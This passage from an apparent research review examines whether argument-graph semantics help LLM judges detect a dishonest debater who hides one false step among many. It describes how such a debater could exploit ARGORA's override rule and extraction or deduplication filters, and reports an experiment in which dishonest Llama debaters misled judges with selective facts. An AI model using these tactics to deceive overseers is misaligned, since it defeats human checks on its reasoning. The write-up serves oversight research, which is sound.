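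Without this training, Qwen3-8B was less accurate with the graph. On 750 claims divided equally among the three verdicts, it was right 58.5% of the time when it wrote and scored arguments for DF-QuAD and 63.5% of the time when it answered directly. With the best trained scorer, the graph-based method reached 67.7%, compared with 65.9% for the best model trained to answer directly. On 1,746 real-world claims, the best graph-based version scored 47.1% and the best direct one 48.5%, on a balanced measure where guessing would give 33.3%.

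Training also changed how well the scores tracked argument quality. In a separate test, GPT-5 wrote sets of four arguments in descending order of quality. The untrained scorer's rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with this order, compared with 0.71 for the scorer with the most accurate verdicts on the 750 claims. An additional training objective raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on those claims fell back to 58.4%. Readers can still see from the most accurate system's scores how it reached a verdict, but a high score is a less reliable sign of a good argument.

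### Removing one argument at a time

*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses graphs to choose between several answers to a question. Three copies of a model, acting as experts, each propose an answer and then write arguments for and against the proposals. A coordinating model assigns base scores, and a gradual semantics, by default DF-QuAD, computes a strength for each answer. To explain the result, the system deletes one link at a time and recalculates the strengths. If deleting the link from an argument lowers the winning answer's strength from 0.8 to 0.5, that argument contributed 0.3.

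The system also asks an AI judge for a second opinion. This judge sees the proposed answers and a compressed transcript but not the graph's scores, and states its confidence in each answer. When the graph and the judge favour different answers, the system follows the judge only under certain conditions:

- The judge's confidence in its favourite must exceed the graph's confidence in its own favourite by a set margin. For example, if the graph gives its winner 40% and the judge gives another answer 70%, the override can go ahead if the margin is 10 points.
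- Deleting a single link must be enough to make the judge's favourite win in the graph.
- The deletion must bring the graph closer to the judge's opinion by enough to justify the changes it makes to the other strengths.

The researchers evaluated the system with GPT-4o-mini on seven sets of multiple-choice questions. The baselines were the same model answering directly and a majority vote of three attempts. With DF-QuAD and the override, the system was more accurate than the best baseline on four sets, equally accurate on one and less accurate on two. The largest gain was on questions about common misconceptions, from 82.6% to 88.2%. The override left accuracy unchanged on four sets and changed it by only one or two questions on each of the other three.

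The three sets that need long, multi-step reasoning are the most relevant to hidden errors. They are murder mysteries, puzzles about where characters think an object is, and problems of assigning people to tasks. ARGORA's accuracy on them was 66.4%, 52.3% and 56.4%, against 63.2%, 52.3% and 54.8% for the best baselines. The graph also barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On average, the strongest correct answer led by 0.021 on the mysteries and 0.003 on the object puzzles, and trailed by 0.047 on the assignment problems. Jin and colleagues attribute the weak results on the object puzzles and assignment problems mainly to the limits of GPT-4o-mini.

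Alice could exploit the condition that a single deletion must be enough to change the system's answer. If her answer has 64 separate supporters at 0.98 and no attackers, deleting any one supporter leaves it at 1.00. Deleting anything else is unlikely to raise another answer above that, so the system would keep Alice's answer however sure the outside judge was that it was wrong.

Jin and colleagues also came closer than the other researchers to testing hidden errors. They wrote one fictional report of a ransomware attack with four deliberate inconsistencies. In one, the address of the criminals' website contained the victim's name, which the group supposedly responsible would avoid. In another, the attackers announced the theft on the day the victim restored its systems, which was too early for extortion. Three experts based on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model identified all four inconsistencies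 and classified the report as fabricated. A single copy of the same model identified none, and two much larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also judged the report genuine.

The researchers chose and wrote this one report, and any of its four flaws could have raised suspicion. A model that knew how ransomware groups behave could recognise each flaw on reading it, but nobody could recognise Alice's false step that way.

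### Predicting who won a debate

Han and colleagues applied argument graphs to 2,186 yes-or-no questions about human debates and discussions, and compared several methods. The material included online arguments, formal debates before an audience, US Supreme Court cases and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, better of two versions | 65.7 |
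| DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering directly | 74.4 |
| Perplexity Decider answering directly | 77.0 |
| Qnt-Arg, their new method | 78.4 |

Qnt-Arg writes arguments on behalf of the people who spoke in the debate, scores the arguments and links separately, and applies DF-QuAD. Perplexity Decider, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer, supplies the starting score for the claim. Qnt-Arg answered 31 more questions correctly than Perplexity Decider alone. With the starting score fixed at 0.5, its accuracy fell to 74.8%, about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash without any graph. As with MArgE, accuracy depended heavily on the model's own estimate of the claim.

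The argument graph helped most when the model was unsure. When Perplexity Decider was at least 80% confident, adding the graph corrected 25 answers and made 33 correct answers wrong.

One comparison by Han and colleagues is good evidence for running the semantics exactly. A language model given the same graph, with all its scores and weights, judged the debate correctly 75.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the DF-QuAD calculation. The model evidently didn't combine the numbers as well as the formula did, at least in this task. Replacing DF-QuAD with grounded semantics and passing the accepted arguments to a language model gave 75.4% accuracy.

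Sanayei and colleagues found a related weakness a year earlier, when they tested whether models rank a debate's arguments as a formal semantics would. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, read debates from an online encyclopedia and from the play *Twelve Angry Men* without seeing the argument graphs. The researchers compared the models' rankings with those of the QuAD semantics, with every base score set to 0.5. With plain instructions, the average correlation was only 0.11 on both sets. Worked examples and step-by-step instructions raised it to 0.46 on the encyclopedia debates and 0.35 on the play.

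The correlation was also lower in the two long acts of the play, with 39 and 33 arguments, than in the short one, with 11. When the researchers reordered the arguments but kept the same attacks and supports, the correlation for Llama 3 70B with the best instructions fell from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. QuAD gives the same ranking in any order. These models date from 2024, and larger ones did better, so current models may come closer to QuAD.

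The correct answers in the debate study record who won a case, whether the original poster changed their mind, or which side gained more votes from the audience, rather than facts about the disputed question. In a debate on allowing performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the correct answer was that the side in favour won, because its share of the audience rose by 19 points. If a dishonest debater won by hiding a false step, a system would have to predict that win to be marked correct.

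Han and colleagues also tested grounded semantics on fact-checking with evidence from the web, where the labels do concern truth. Each passage became an argument, and when two passages contradicted each other, the more credible one attacked the other. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the article attributed the tear to vomiting. The scorer rated the article as more credible than its headline, so grounded semantics excluded the headline and the final model answered correctly.

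But most questions had no such conflict. With ten passages per question, grounded semantics accepted all the passages for 73%, 82% and 94% of the questions in the three sets, so it added nothing to what the model already had. Using the semantics only when it rejected something raised accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 points over a model that only read the passages. If Bob raised no objection to Alice's 64 steps, there would be no conflict there either.

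### Steps that never reach the graph

All these systems need a language model to turn text into a graph, and if the model leaves out a false step, that step can't affect the verdict. As part of the ranking experiment, Sanayei and colleagues asked models to reconstruct the links of each debate. On *Twelve Angry Men*, models given the best instructions recovered on average 63% of the links with the right direction and type, and only 56% of the links they reported were correct.

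If a model built Alice's graph with the same success rate and missed true and false steps equally often, it would leave out about 24 of her 64 links and miss the false step 37% of the time. When the false step was missing, a judge could check every step in the graph, find them all true and accept $G$. A proof with numbered steps should be easier to turn into a graph than a dramatic dialogue, so the real rate of missed steps might be much lower, but none of these studies measured it.

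Jin and colleagues remove arguments whose wording is too similar to others in the graph, partly because near-duplicates push strengths towards their limits. MArgE can also merge similar arguments. Such filters make sense when several experts repeat one another, but Alice's claims come in pairs with almost the same words, such as $P \Rightarrow G$ and $(P \Rightarrow G) \Rightarrow G$. A filter that kept one claim from every pair through all six rounds would leave a single step. If $G$ is false, that step would be the false one only 1 time in 64.

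Qnt-Arg compresses the material even more. Its deeper version writes three arguments for each speaker, so a debate between Alice and Bob would become a graph with seven nodes, including the claim itself. The models may also add reasons that the speakers didn't give. This is reasonable for predicting how an audience will react to a speech, but seven nodes can't keep 64 necessary steps separate, so the scorer would receive a few plausible summaries of Alice's case.

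Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, tested how well a language model can check argument graphs. They took 112 short texts with correct graphs drawn by people, and damaged the graphs by removing a required field, duplicating an identifier, pointing a link at something that didn't exist, or making arguments support each other in a circle. The model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, caught 93% to 100% of each type of damage in all three of its attempts. It also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed between identical requests for 6% of the correct graphs. An ordinary program found every defect and never objected to a correct graph.

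Bąba and Chudziak recommend using automatic checks first, then a semantics, then a language model for what remains. One of the checks requires every statement in the graph to appear word for word in the source text. This would stop a model from rewriting Alice's false step as something true, but not from leaving it out. If the graph contained all 64 steps, it would pass the automatic checks and grounded semantics would accept its main claim, so the language model would receive it with no warnings. In this experiment, Bąba and Chudziak damaged the structure of the graph and didn't test whether the reviewer notices a false or missing statement. They also point out that in systems like ArgLLM, nobody checks the base scores or whether each link should be an attack or a support.

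### Which studies hid a false step?

| Study | Arguments in the graph | What counted as correct | Deliberate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | Up to 36 pros and cons, written by models | Whether the claim is true | None |
| Freedman and colleagues | One layer of pros and cons | True, false or uncertain | None |
| Jin and colleagues | Pros and cons for each proposed answer | The right answer | Four, in one fictional report |
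| Misra and colleagues | 20 or 40 arguments from both sides | Nothing, only agreement between judges | None |
| Han and colleagues | A few per speaker, or up to ten passages | Who won, or whether a claim is true | None |
| Sanayei and colleagues | Up to 39 from real or fictional debates | QuAD's own ranking | None |
| Bąba and Chudziak | 3 to 10 statements | A graph drawn by people | One structural defect per damaged graph |

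No published experiment seems to have planted one false statement in a long argument whose conclusion needs every step, then tested whether a semantics helps a judge reject the argument. The arguments in these graphs are mostly separate reasons for or against a claim, which is the case DF-QuAD and similar rules were designed for. So the gains in accuracy are some evidence that a semantics can combine ordinary pros and cons, but only weak evidence about whether it would help a judge with Alice's argument.

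Such an experiment would have to include true arguments of the same length and form. Otherwise, a system that rejected every long argument would get a perfect score.

### When a few checks make a judge worse

An informal experiment from 2026 tested what happens when a weak judge can verify only part of a debate. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three fictional worlds. One copy defended the right answer and the other defended a plausible wrong one. Both debaters had a page of facts about each world, but the judge couldn't see these pages. Before deciding, the judge could ask a fixed number of questions about the debaters' statements, and another copy of the model answered each with "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table gives the percentage of debates that the dishonest debater won, with 318 debates for each entry.

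| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 |

Both judges made more mistakes when they could ask a few questions than when they could ask none. The larger judge made no mistakes with 20 questions, but in only 39 debates.

The experimenter looked at debates that the judges had decided correctly when they couldn't ask questions and wrongly when they could. About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from misleading answers to its questions. For example, the judge asked if the text said that a government had paid a penalty without dispute. The answer was "no", although the text said that the government had paid and didn't mention a dispute, and this made the honest debater look wrong. In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, it asked about a true but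 irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and concluded that this debater had the better case.

These debates weren't obfuscated, because both debaters could see all the facts and the honest one could locate any false statement. But Alice's argument could lead a judge to make the same mistake as the smaller judge. One true step out of 64 is almost no evidence for $G$, yet in the experiment one confirmed statement was sometimes enough to change the verdict. Grounded semantics leads to a similar mistake when it accepts $G$ because the judge has confirmed the one step that Bob disputed.
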